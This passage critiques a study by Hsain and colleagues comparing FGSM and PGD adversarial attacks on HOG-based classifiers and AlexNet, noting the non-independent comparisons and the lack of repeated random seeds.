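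FGSM did more harm than PGD to every classical classifier at every setting, 32 comparisons in all. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD exploits high-level features of VGG-16 that HOG discards, while FGSM damages edges directly. But AlexNet also fell further under FGSM, to about 77 per cent, compared with 83 per cent under PGD, so the result is not limited to HOG. PGD's tendency to overfit to its source model could explain both cases.

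The 32 comparisons are also not fully independent, because all the adversarial examples came from one VGG-16. Hsain and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with different random seeds, so chance may have affected the results. Their small neural network scored 48.5 per cent on clean images in one run and 42.0 per cent in another with the same HOG settings.
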